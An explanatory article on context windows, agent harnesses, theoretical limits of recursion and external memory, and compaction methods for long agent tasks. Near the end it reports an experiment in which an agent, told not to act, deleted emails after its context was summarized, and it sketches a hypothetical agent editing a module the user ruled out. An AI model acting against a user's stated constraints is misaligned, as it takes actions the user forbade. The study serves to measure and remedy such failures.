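# Self-improving agent harnesses and the limits of the context window

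## Context windows and agent harnesses

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it takes an action, reads the result and acts again. People use agents to repair bugs in large code bases, operate websites and carry out analyses that last for hours or days. The model only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, stores state, runs tools and determines when to stop. Some authors call this software a "scaffold" or "scaffolding". The context window is the limit on how much text a model can read in one call. Long tasks produce more text than the window holds, so the harness has to select which text to include. Researchers have recently built agents that rewrite their own harness, including the code that makes that selection.

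### Tokens and the size of the window

Developers measure context windows in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token may be a single character, a whole word or a piece of a long word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token, or 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. A window of 200,000 tokens therefore holds about 120,000 to 160,000 words, roughly the length of a long novel. Instructions, tool descriptions, documents, earlier messages and tool results all take up room in the window, and the answer the model is writing usually does too.

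Product Talk's *Context Rot*, a guide for practitioners, lists three constraints on the size of context windows: the computation needed to process the input, the memory needed to hold intermediate values, and the length of the inputs used in training.

The computation needed to process a text grows faster than the text's length. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the token with itself and every token before it. For *n* tokens, that makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons, and each layer repeats them several times in parallel. The formula gives about 20 billion comparisons for 200,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million, so five times as much text requires about twenty-five times as many comparisons.

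Memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the context, but each token takes a lot of memory. For every token, each layer computes a key, which later tokens are matched against, and a value, which holds the information they draw on. The server stores both so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. ApX, a site that catalogues model specifications, lists one of Google's open Gemma 4 models as having 48 layers, 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values), 256 numbers per head and a format that takes two bytes per number. Keys and values together then need 2 × 8 × 256 × 2 = 8,192 bytes per token in each layer, or about 393 kilobytes per token across all 48. At 256,000 tokens, they would take up roughly 100 gigabytes for a single user.

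Google's engineers avoid most of that memory use. In five of every six layers, a token attends only to the latest 1,024 tokens, so these layers can discard older keys and values. If the remaining eight layers use the same sizes, the total falls to about 17 gigabytes. However, only those eight layers give a token direct access to distant text.

The third constraint is training. A model learns to use distant text by training on examples where that text matters. Long examples take a lot of computing resources to train on, for the reasons just given, and documents whose last page depends on the first are scarce. A developer can configure a model to accept longer inputs than those it was trained on, but it may not use them well.

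### Why the model keeps nothing between calls

Most research on self-improving harnesses uses a frozen model, whose weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same while its harness changes. The model computes its output from only its weights and the current input, and the call leaves no trace in the weights. Product Talk explains that a chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the application usually resends the entire history on every turn.

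Providers make this repetition cheaper by keeping the keys and values of text they have already processed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices for the company's current leading model of $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from such a cache. Caching also saves time, but a cached token takes up as much of the context window as a new one.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The harness first assembles the input from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the task, and the record of what has happened so far. It sends this to the model, which returns some reasoning and a tool call, for instance to run the failing test. The harness parses the call and runs the command in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. It then trims the output if necessary and adds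 the call and its result to the record. The cycle repeats with the longer record until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out. The full record of one attempt, including the model's outputs, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the software that does all this into four parts.

- Context and state management builds the input for each turn. It separates working notes on the current task from experience gathered on earlier ones, and it hides or shortens old results before they overflow the window. Compaction, which replaces older text with something shorter such as a summary, belongs here.
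- Agent control limits the number of turns, breaks repetitive loops, switches between planning and carrying out a plan, and passes subtasks to other model instances.
- The action interface translates the model's output into shell commands, file edits or mouse clicks. It also cuts down the raw output of each tool and can load tool descriptions only when the model needs them.
- Verification and recovery steps in when the model signals that it is done. It runs tests or other checks and returns any failure to the model for repair.

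Only the first part mainly manages the context window, but the others also determine how fast it fills. If a tool prints a whole log file when ten lines would do, later components can recover the space only by discarding something. An undetected loop keeps adding the same useless result. Shah and Kathrotia review evaluations in which the same model failed in different ways in different commercial harnesses, including by overflowing the context window. The typical failure varied with the design of the harness rather than the model family. Tokens used per solved task varied by up to a factor of ten.

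Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player must work out, show how much a harness can affect a model's performance. The developer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's default harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the same weights in a harness supplied by OpenAI, at a cost of $19,000. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. This is a single benchmark, and its games probably favour such changes because they reward remembering one's own experiments.

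Building harnesses has only recently had a name. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, credits the term "harness engineering" to Viv Trivedy. Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, recalls that nobody at an industry retreat in early 2026 had heard of it. The next retreat, whose notes appeared in July, had a whole session on it, and most of the discussion about guiding agents concerned managing context.

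### How a task outgrows its window

Tool results alone can overflow an agent's context window. If an agent makes 150 tool calls and each returns 3,000 tokens, about the length of a few hundred lines of code or a medium-sized test report, the results total 450,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a session with the company's coding agent, assumes a window of 200,000 tokens, of which the opening instructions take 4,200. The remaining space would hold 65 results, fewer than half of the 150, even if the model's own words took no space.

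Resending the record also gets expensive. If all 150 results did fit, the model would read the first one 150 times and about 34 million tokens in total over the task. At Fable 5.2's prices, that would cost about $272 without a cache or about $10 with one, excluding any charge for writing to the cache.

A larger window is the obvious remedy, and by late 2026 the leading developers all offered windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, has the same limits, according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1 million tokens, with up to 128,000 of output, for the first model in Fable 5.2's generation. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes a million-token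 window as standard for its Gemini models, and the comparison site AI Toolbox lists exactly 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026. Open models that users can run on their own machines tend to have smaller windows. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists up to 256,000 tokens for that model's family.

The example's 450,000 tokens fit easily into a one-million-token window. A task two or three times as long would not fit, because at 3,000 tokens per call even GPT-6 Astra reaches its input limit after about 300 calls. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens" in long-running tasks, which is several windows' worth. Filling a large window is also expensive. Once a request exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price of the entire request and raises the output price by half.

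### Advertised window and effective context

The other difficulty with large windows is that a model may accept a long text without using it well. A model's effective context is the longest input with which it still performs a given task well, and it is often shorter than the window. Practitioners call the decline in quality as input grows "context rot".

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) measured the decline in *Recursive Language Models*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a window of 272,000 tokens, three kinds of task and varied the input from about 8,000 to about a million tokens. In the easiest, the model had to find one phrase or number in unrelated text, so the amount of relevant material stayed the same as the input grew. In the next, OOLONG, the model must categorize each question in a long list and combine the categories into one answer. It needs nearly every line to do this, so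 the work grows in proportion to the length. The hardest, OOLONG-Pairs, asks about pairs of entries in such a list. A thousand entries form 499,500 pairs, and doubling the list roughly quadruples the work.

GPT-5 maintained its performance on the search for a single item as the text grew. Its performance on OOLONG declined with length, and on OOLONG-Pairs it declined sooner and further. In the main comparison, it scored 44.0 out of 100 on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens, less than half its window, and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs at 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's effective context depends on how the work in a task grows with the length of the text, so it has no single value.

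The exact scores deserve some caution because the samples were small, with 50 tasks from OOLONG and 20 queries from OOLONG-Pairs. The answer to an OOLONG-Pairs query is a list, which may be long, so some of the failures may come from writing the output rather than reading the input. GPT-5 is also well behind the models of late 2026, which have improved a great deal on at least one kind of task.

In the MRCR retrieval test, a model reads a long artificial conversation containing several nearly identical requests, eight in the version used here, and must reproduce the reply to a particular one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement, the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on those of 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% and 96.3%. Google Cloud puts retrieval over Gemini's long window at above 99%,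 but doesn't tie the figure to this harder test. Smaller open models score much lower; the best Gemma 4 score that Google DeepMind reports on eight-request MRCR is 66.4% at 128,000 tokens, half of the family's largest window.

For looking things up, the effective context of the best models now comes close to the advertised window. The scores don't show that this is true of other work. MRCR, the only test in OpenAI's long-context table, hides eight items however long the conversation is. That makes it closer to the easiest of the three tasks given to GPT-5 than to the two on which that model's performance broke down. Anthropic's *Context windows* still warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, and that Claude's strong retrieval scores depend on what is in the window as well as on how much fits. Practitioners told Fowler much the same, and one of them keeps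 the standing instruction file for agents below 200 lines.

Reading an agent's trajectory involves both kinds of task. Finding the error message from the twelfth test run is retrieval, while noticing that nine failed repairs out of forty share a cause requires comparing entries across the whole record. Long context windows are least proven at this second task.

The harness has to handle text that does not fit into the context window and text that fits but that the model uses badly. Human engineers have so far written most of the code that does this, but current models are also good at writing software. The question is whether an agent that rewrites its own harness, while its model stays fixed, can complete tasks that the context window would otherwise prevent it from completing, and whether it can do so reliably without human supervision.

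## What escaping a context limit could mean, and what theory allows

A context window can hold up an agent in four different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

- The input may be longer than the window. A code base of three million tokens does not fit into a window of one million, however simple the question about it.
- The record of the work may outgrow the window even though little of it still matters. An agent that adds up a million numbers one by one produces a very long record, but at any moment it needs only the running total and its place in the list.
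- The problem may require more working memory than the window holds. If a million names arrive one at a time and the agent has to report the first repetition, it has to keep every name it has met so far.
- The agent may need lessons from earlier tasks. With a frozen model, whatever the agent worked out yesterday is gone unless the harness stored it and puts it back into the window.

A running summary is enough for the sum but doesn't help with the names. Anyone who claims that an agent has escaped its context limit should therefore say which limit they mean.

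The claim that agents can escape by rewriting their own harness rests on five premises:

1. Storage outside the window can, in principle, do the work of a larger window.
2. Practical methods of moving text in and out of the window lose little that matters.
3. Agents can find better harnesses than the ones people give them.
4. The gains survive fair tests, such as a matched-compute baseline (the unchanged harness with the same computation and feedback), and they last.
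5. The resulting agent works reliably with nobody watching.

Mathematics can settle only the premise about outside storage. The others need experiments.

### What a bounded window can compute

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives the most direct analysis. It studies a model that can hand a subtask to a fresh copy of itself. When the model writes a call, the harness suspends the current context and opens a new one that contains only the subtask. When the copy writes a return, the harness deletes the copy's context and adds only the answer to the caller's. Copies can also make calls, so the suspended contexts form a stack.

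Local space is the length of the longest single context in the stack, and global space is the total length of all the contexts. If ten contexts of 500 tokens each are open, the local space is 500 tokens and the global space is 5,000. Only the local space has to fit into the window, because the harness can keep suspended contexts on disk.

To measure what the model can compute in a given local space, Yang and colleagues compare it with a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer. A Turing machine follows fixed rules and reads and writes an endless tape one cell at a time. TIME(*T*) is the class of yes-or-no problems that it can solve in O(*T*) steps, meaning at most a constant multiple of *T*. SPACE(*S*) is the class that it can solve with O(*S*) cells, however long it takes. Here *S* is the local space, which may grow with the input and is at least as long as the input.

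Suppose the model writes until its context is full and then stops. It can write at most *S* tokens, and because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, the whole run takes about *S* × *S* steps. Whatever the model solves this way therefore lies within TIME(*S*²), apart from logarithmic factors. It can also simulate a Turing machine at one step per token, so it can solve everything in TIME(*S*).

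If the harness erases or summarizes old text, the model can keep writing indefinitely. The context then no longer limits the number of steps, but it still limits how much text the model can hold at once. With the weights fixed, the contents of the window determine everything that happens next. A Turing machine with about *S* cells can copy the window onto its tape and reproduce the run token by token, so any problem the model solves this way lies in SPACE(*S*). This argument applies to every rule for choosing what to keep, so a better summary cannot get around this limit.

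A good summary can reach this limit, though. In Yang and colleagues' construction, the model writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, recording what changed on the tape. When this log gets too long, the model replaces it with a description of the current tape. These summaries increase the total number of tokens by only about half. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) also shows that a window of length *S* corresponds exactly to SPACE(*S*). Recursion to a fixed depth has the same limit, because a fixed number of contexts of length *S* can hold only a constant multiple of *S* tokens.

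Recursion is more powerful without a depth limit. Suppose the model must find the state of a Turing machine after *t* steps, and the tape is far too long for the context window. The state after *t* steps depends on the state and the symbol being read after *t* − 1 steps, so the model makes a recursive call for each, applies the machine's rule and returns the result. It can find the contents of any cell the same way. Each context holds the input, a step number, a cell number and a few returned answers. A step number of a trillion takes only forty binary digits, and *S* digits can count to about 2^*S*. Contexts of length *S* are therefore enough to follow a computation whose length is exponential in *S*, which gives TIME(2^O(*S*)).

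Theorists have proved only some of the gaps between these ceilings. If the window grows polynomially with the input (as its square or cube, say), the three ceilings become three well-known classes: P for plain generation, PSPACE for any single-context method and EXPTIME for deep recursion. Each contains the one before. P and EXPTIME provably differ, so deep recursion can solve some problems that plain generation cannot. At least one of the gaps between P and PSPACE and between PSPACE and EXPTIME must therefore exist, but neither has been proved. Yang and colleagues describe the second as "widely believed to be strict". A computation that uses only *S* cells may still run for an exponentially long time, because the cells can hold exponentially many different contents. It is therefore conceivable that every exponentially long computation has an equivalent that needs little memory.

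### A small game tree

A simple game shows how the stack works. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and a player whose turn begins with an empty pile loses. A position is a Win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a Lose, and a Lose if every move leads to a Win. For each position, the model tries taking one stone before two and stops as soon as a move leads to a Lose. With four stones, the evaluation runs as follows.

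1. The context for 4 stones calls 3, which calls 2, which calls 1, which calls 0. Five contexts are now open.
2. The empty pile returns Lose, so 1 returns Win.
3. The context for 2 has received a Win and tries its other move, which leads to 0. That returns Lose, so 2 returns Win.
4. The context for 3 tries its other move, which leads to 1. That context calls 0 again and returns Win. Both moves from 3 lead to a Win, so 3 returns Lose.
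5. The context for 4 has found a Lose, so it returns Win. The player should take one stone.

The run opens eight contexts. A single transcript with one entry for each call and one for each answer would have 16 entries. No context ever holds more than three entries (a pile and two answers), and the whole stack never holds more than five.

The drawback is repeated work, since the run evaluates a pile of one stone twice and an empty pile three times. With 30 stones, the same procedure opens 177,145 contexts to evaluate only 31 different positions. A harness that saved each result in a table would evaluate each position only once.

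The general construction has the same weakness, but worse. Without saved results, following a Turing machine for *T* steps may take about 4^*T* calls, so twenty steps could need a trillion. Yang and colleagues note that saving results in external storage reduces the number of calls to 2^O(*S*), but their basic model does not include such storage. The stack may also grow to exponentially many contexts. Deep recursion still needs as much memory as before, but keeps nearly all of it outside the context window.

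Recursion also doesn't shorten an input that the model has to read. The local space in the theorem is *n* + O(*s*), where *n* is the length of the input and *s* is the extra working space. If the answer is a single sentence in a long document, recursion helps only if that sentence is in the active context or the model can fetch it. A model working on a code base larger than its window therefore needs a harness that lets it read the code piece by piece, as the Recursive Language Models of Zhang and colleagues do.

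### Models trained to use recursion

The theorems establish that suitable transformers exist. Yang and colleagues also tested whether real ones can learn the procedure, using two kinds of search.

The first was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on records of a standard backtracking search. In each context, the model was given the puzzle and the values chosen so far. It returned an answer if the outcome was already clear. Otherwise it called a new context with one more variable set, and tried the opposite value if that failed. The model answered 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones correctly. On hard puzzles, which were not in the training data, it scored 64%. Guessing would score 50%, and the best of the larger models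 that other researchers had tested with ordinary prompts scored 52.9%.

This comparison is weak evidence for recursion. The small model was trained on such puzzles, whereas the larger ones were general-purpose models of an earlier generation. The comparison included no model trained on the same puzzles without recursion, and each level had only 100 test puzzles.

The second experiment did have that control. Yang and colleagues trained the same model of about 3.2 million parameters from scratch three times to decide whether the player to move can force a win in Go on a 4×4 board. Each training run used the same searches by an exact solver, but in a different format. The formats were a single long transcript, a single context that erases finished parts of the search and keeps their results (called PENCIL), and recursive calls.

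| Format | Searches reproduced exactly, familiar lengths | Searches reproduced exactly, longer than in training | Largest active context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long transcript | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| Single context with erasure | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

The format probably accounts for the differences, since the model and the positions were the same. But the scoring supplied the correct preceding text at every step, so errors could not build up. When the models ran freely on 256 positions of familiar lengths and had to produce a valid proof, the gap was smaller, at 81.6%, 90.6% and 96.9%. The longest transcript for familiar lengths would fit easily into any modern window, so the experiment supports the practical value of short, clean contexts more than it tests the theoretical ceiling. Both experiments also changed the model's weights, which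 a self-improving harness with a frozen model cannot do.

### Whether rewriting the harness raises the ceiling

Real harnesses do more than manage a stack, so Yang and colleagues also consider a much wider class of controllers. These can be any fixed, deterministic programs that query models and tools and start new runs of themselves or of other controllers. Each run may hold at most *L* symbols at a time, including its working data and current queries and answers.

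They prove that such a system stays within TIME(2^O(*L*)) if recursion is unlimited and within SPACE(*L*) if its depth is constant, as long as the models and tools need no more than comparable resources. Simple calls and returns already reach these bounds, so a more elaborate controller adds no asymptotic power. The proof for unlimited depth uses the fact that a run's input string determines its result, and only 2^O(*L*) strings have length *L* or less. One can list them all in a table and fill in the results over repeated passes, looking up each recursive call among the entries already filled in. Each pass either adds at least one entry or ends the process, so the computation takes time at most exponential in *L*.

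This theorem is about fixed controllers, and Yang and colleagues do not discuss harnesses that rewrite themselves. It seems to cover them too, by a familiar argument about stored programs. Suppose the fixed controller is an interpreter, a program that reads other programs as text and runs them, and that text is the current harness. When the agent rewrites its harness, the text changes but the interpreter does not. If the harness code takes up *c* symbols and its working data *w*, the interpreter needs room for roughly *c* + *w*. As long as that stays within *L*, the entire self-rewriting system counts as one fixed controller, and the same ceiling applies.

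This is an inference, not a published result. It holds only if the code fits within the local budget and both the model that proposes changes and the tests that evaluate them behave as fixed functions. This excludes tests whose results depend on a changing outside world.

The interpreter and whatever it can access set the ceiling, which may be far above what the first harness used. An agent whose first harness only summarizes could write one that makes recursive calls, and so move from SPACE(*S*) to TIME(2^O(*S*)). The agent would gain computational power, although the interpreter could have run the better harness from the start.

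### Adding a store that the agent can write to

Yang and colleagues model tools as fixed functions from one string to another, so the same query always gets the same answer. A calculator fits this description, but a file does not, because what the agent reads from it depends on what it wrote there earlier. Most agents that write software can read and write files, so their limit may be higher.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had already examined what a writable store adds. Schuurmans connected a frozen Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a dictionary, which stores values under names. A fixed loop fetches the prompt stored under "op", inserts any stored values the prompt refers to and sends it to the model. The loop then carries out the assignments in the model's reply, one of which selects the next prompt. Schuurmans restricted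 the loop to simple pattern matching and counting so that it would not do the real computing.

The prompts imitate a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. This machine is universal, so it can run any program written on its tape. Each state has its own prompt. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then goes to state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in A if it was 1. From the tape, the model receives only the current symbol, so the prompts don't get longer as the tape grows. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the correct reply every time.

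Given unlimited storage and perfect repetition, this system can therefore carry out any computation with a fixed window, so outside storage can in principle substitute for a larger window. The result also supports the argument about interpreters. The prompts are the system's program, and they sit in the same memory that the model writes to, so a program could change its own instructions while the loop stayed the same. Since the system is already universal, no such change could let it compute anything new.

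Two later papers reach similar conclusions using different methods. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) replaced the dictionary with a long string that serves as the memory. Their model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads from the front of the string and adds its output to the end, so it later reads its own output. With a single prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. It sometimes had to write two symbols in one step, because the string could never grow beyond its original length if it wrote only one each time. *Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) restates the universality of models with external memory and makes explicit that the memory has to grow with the input and that retrieval has to meet a stated assumption.

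*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) shows why the store has to be writable. It compares common agent designs with a fixed context size. An agent that works through nested subtasks, with a limit on the number of subtasks at each level, is equivalent to a pushdown automaton, a machine that can access only the top of a stack. Adding stateless retrieval leaves the agent in that class, because a query of limited length can distinguish only a limited number of things. Retrieval that keeps state makes the agent universal. It can also save a great deal of time, because the agent can look up a shared intermediate result instead of deriving it again, as with the saved results in the game with 30 stones.

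Viriyasuthee assumes a fixed context, whereas the earlier theorems of Yang and colleagues let the window, and the precision of the model's internal numbers, grow with the input. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that such results describe a family of ever larger models, but people deploy one model with one window. They prove that with a single fixed window, a system that relies on summaries has only constant memory. It is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are equal.

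| Method | Window grows with the input | Window stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | between TIME(*S*) and about TIME(*S*²) | finite automaton |
| Summaries within one context | SPACE(*S*) | finite automaton |
| Recursion of unlimited depth, without a writable store | TIME(2^O(*S*)) | pushdown automaton |
| Readable and writable store | any computable problem | any computable problem |

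Long-established theorems show that finite automata, pushdown automata and universal machines differ in what they can compute, and these results apply to agents with fixed windows. The limits should not worry anyone with a large window, however. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a million-token window has 10^5,000,000 possible contents, so an agent will exhaust its budget long before it runs out of states.

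Universality is also easy to achieve. Cui and colleagues note that if the harness can run Python programs, the whole system is universal whatever the model does. A coding agent with a shell and unlimited disk space is therefore universal even if its model is poor. In Schuurmans's experiment, several models failed, and the one that succeeded needed carefully worded prompts and could not reliably follow if-then-else instructions. Current models are far better at following instructions, but a long computation still requires every step to be correct.

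### What is left to improve

If outside storage already makes an agent universal, any benefit of self-modification must come from something other than making more problems computable. The proofs guarantee that a suitable way of breaking up a problem exists, but the one they supply, imitating a Turing machine step by step, is useless for repairing software, so a person or a system has to find a good one. The proofs also treat one problem at a time, so they don't address which lessons an agent should carry from one task to the next. Cui and colleagues add that even when a problem is computable, the model may not be able to learn the solution or apply it robustly.

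*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision is not universal, while an agent with a memory and simple tools is. The paper also tests three frozen models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. In one condition, the model answered in a single response. In the other, it worked as an agent, choosing and carrying out one operation at a time while the harness kept the expression in memory. At 30 operations, the agents were ahead by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short expressions they were sometimes level or behind, because each extra call can introduce an error. For GLM-4.5-Air, the stepwise method cut mathematical errors from 341 to 126 but raised failures of format or output length from 11 to 90. A better harness might reduce these format and length failures.

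Harnesses have even more room to improve in efficiency. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, hold the model's ability fixed and work out how many calls and how much reading different harnesses need. In one example, a task has *n* intermediate results that the agent needs again later in a scrambled order. If the context has room for *C* results and the store for *M*, the smallest possible number of model calls is proportional to *n*²/(*C* + *M*) + *n*. With about a thousand results, room for ten in the context and no store, the formula gives about 100,000. With a store that holds them all, it gives about 2,000. Both harnesses can finish the task, but the one without a store may need too many calls to be practical.

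Zhao and colleagues also measured such differences with GPT-6 Astra, on 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem depends on an earlier answer.

| Harness | Input tokens per chain | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole chain | 1,311 | 65 of 70 |
| One call per problem, with the full history | 35,124 | 67 of 70 |
| One call per problem, with only the answers it needs, plus a check | 3,217 | 70 of 70 |

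Sending only the necessary answers took one-eleventh as much input as resending the full history. The differences in accuracy are small and may be due as much to the check as to the shorter prompts. The single call was the cheapest, so splitting a task that fits comfortably into the window is not always worthwhile.

Checking matters more when single steps are less reliable. In another test, on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, GPT-6 Astra made an error in about 4.9% of steps. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect chain is 0.951^16, or about 45%, and the model completed 51 of 100. A harness can check the work every *k* steps and redo any stretch that fails. Frequent checks use more computation, but with rare checks, more work must be redone after an error. Zhao and colleagues show that the best *k* is close to the square root of *c*/*ε*, where *ε* is the error rate per step and *c*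 is the computation a check takes relative to a step. For a check that takes as much computation as one step, their exact formula gives an interval of four. With checks every four steps, only 1 of 100 new chains failed, and each chain took about 25 steps' worth of computation instead of 16. The check in this test was a program that could recognize a correct result with certainty, which agents seldom have for open-ended tasks.

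## Summaries, masking and files: keeping one task going past the window

Storage outside the context window can in principle replace a larger window, but the benefit depends on how much information the harness loses each time it moves text out and on whether the agent can retrieve what it later needs.

Suppose an agent with a 200,000-token window has to speed up a web shop's checkout. Its instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request take up 6,000 tokens. Each turn adds 500 tokens for the reasoning and tool call, plus a 3,000-token result. At turn 12, the user tells the agent not to touch the billing module. After 50 turns, the context contains 181,000 tokens, and the harness has to make room.

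### Four ways to make room

Truncation deletes the oldest turns. It needs no model call and takes no time, but the agent keeps no record of the deleted work and may repeat it.

Observation masking removes old tool outputs and keeps the reasoning and the calls that produced them. *Chapter 8. Compaction*, part of an online book, gives the example of an agent that has read a file. The call and the file's path stay in the transcript, but a short placeholder giving the size of the missing text (8,143 tokens) replaces the contents. If the agent needs the contents again, it can repeat the call. That works for a file that hasn't changed, but not for the output of a test that fails only one time in ten.

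Compaction by summary replaces the old turns with a summary written by a model, which may be the agent's own. It can shrink the text much more than masking can. However, it requires an extra model call that has to read everything it summarizes, and the agent can't recover what the summary leaves out.

Paging moves text to an external store, such as files or a database, and gives the agent tools to search and read it. The name comes from operating systems, which move data between main memory and disk when programs need more memory than the computer has. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. When the window is nearly full, the harness warns the model, which can then save important facts by calling a function. The harness moves older messages to a database and leaves a running summary in the window. The model can later search the database and bring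 messages back.

The four methods compare as follows on the web shop example, with the latest ten turns kept in full. The figures assume 20 tokens per placeholder, a 2,000-token summary and a 500-token index for the external store.

| Method | Tokens afterwards | What leaves the window | The billing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 41,000 | Everything in the first 40 turns | Gone |
| Masking | 61,800 | The first 40 tool results | Still there, since it is not a tool result |
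| Summary | 43,000 | Whatever the summary omits | Depends on the summary |
| Paging | 41,500 | The first 40 turns, which stay in the store | In the store, if the agent thinks to look |

Masking only slows the growth of the context. Each new turn still permanently adds about 520 tokens, so the context in the example would reach 181,000 tokens again after about 230 more turns. Truncation and summaries can be repeated indefinitely, but the agent is still limited to SPACE(*S*). A writable store removes that limit, but an agent that has forgotten a rule has no reason to search the store for it.

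### What editing does to cached input

These edits also interfere with caching. A token's keys and values depend on all the text before it, so a provider can reuse them only up to the first changed token. If the harness deletes one early turn, everything after it counts as new input.

How often a harness edits the context can therefore matter more than how much it removes. A sliding window drops the oldest turn whenever a new one arrives. In the example, each call then reads only 41,000 tokens, but 35,000 of them have moved and count as new. At Fable 5.2's prices, the input for one call costs about 28 cents. If the harness instead leaves the record alone until it reaches 181,000 tokens and then summarizes it to 43,000, the average call reads 112,000 tokens but costs about 5 cents. Spread over the roughly 40 calls between compactions, each compaction adds one to four cents per call, depending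 on whether the summarizing call can use the cache. These figures exclude output and any charge for writing to the cache.

Masking one result per turn disrupts the cache every turn, as the sliding window does, because each new placeholder changes the text ten turns back. Masking many results at once avoids most of this disruption. Fetching text from an external store leaves the cache intact because the harness adds the text at the end.

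### How a rule disappears in two compactions

With summaries, the billing rule could disappear as follows.

1. At turn 50, the harness summarizes the first 40 turns: "Goal: faster checkout. Slow queries in cart, shipping and billing. Cart fixed. User wants billing left alone for now." The rule has survived, but as a remark about what the user wants at the moment.
2. Around turn 90, the harness summarizes that summary together with the next 40 turns, which were all about shipping: "Goal: faster checkout. Cart and shipping fixed. Remaining: slow query in billing."
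3. The agent opens the billing module and starts to edit it.

Every statement in the second summary is true, but the next step it suggests, though otherwise sensible, is the one thing the user ruled out. Nothing in the window indicates that a rule is missing.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested how often this happens in a single compaction. They call such rules side constraints because removing one doesn't change the task's goal, only which ways of reaching it are acceptable. Prompts for summaries tend to cover objectives, the state of the work and next steps, so a summary can easily omit a side constraint.

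In the first experiment, an agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was asked to suggest emails to delete and told "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarized it, and the agent received a scripted message to carry on that didn't authorize any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

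The constraint survived compaction in only 25 of 100 sessions. Losing it raised the share of sessions in which the agent deleted emails from 8% (2 of 25) to 37% (28 of 75). When the user repeated the constraint right after compaction, the agent still violated it in 13 of 100 sessions, so keeping the constraint in context does not guarantee that the agent follows it.

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, and checked whether each was still present after one compaction. On average, only 17% were. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved almost none, because the constraint usually came at the beginning. Results for summaries varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini retained 98% of constraints in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Constraints on how to do the work, rather than on what to produce, were lost most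 often.

Summaries of 10,000 tokens of tool-using history retained up to about 90% of constraints, far more than summaries of 100,000 tokens. Most summarizers also did better when the constraint was near the end. Calling it important helped too, raising one summarizer's retention from 9% to 22%. None of these made the summaries reliable. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that Wang and colleagues found in real bug reports, so the losses are not limited to inserted rules, which may be easier to overlook than ones that belong to the task.

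A small addition to the harness worked much better. A separate model with 9 billion parameters reads only the user's messages and copies any constraint into a list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. When the agent was tested with a choice between two answers, its compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93% to 96%.

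The experiments cover single compactions, so they don't show what happens over a long session. If each compaction independently kept a rule with probability *p*, two would keep it with probability *p*². A 90% chance of keeping the rule would fall to 81%, and a 17% chance would fall to about 3%. Real compactions aren't independent. A rule that reaches the first summary has less text to compete with in the second, but it may also have lost its original wording, as in the billing example.

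Shah and Kathrotia treat the loss of a constraint during compaction as a fault of the harness rather than of the model. An agent with a frozen model could therefore fix it by changing its harness, and keeping a list of constraints takes little code.

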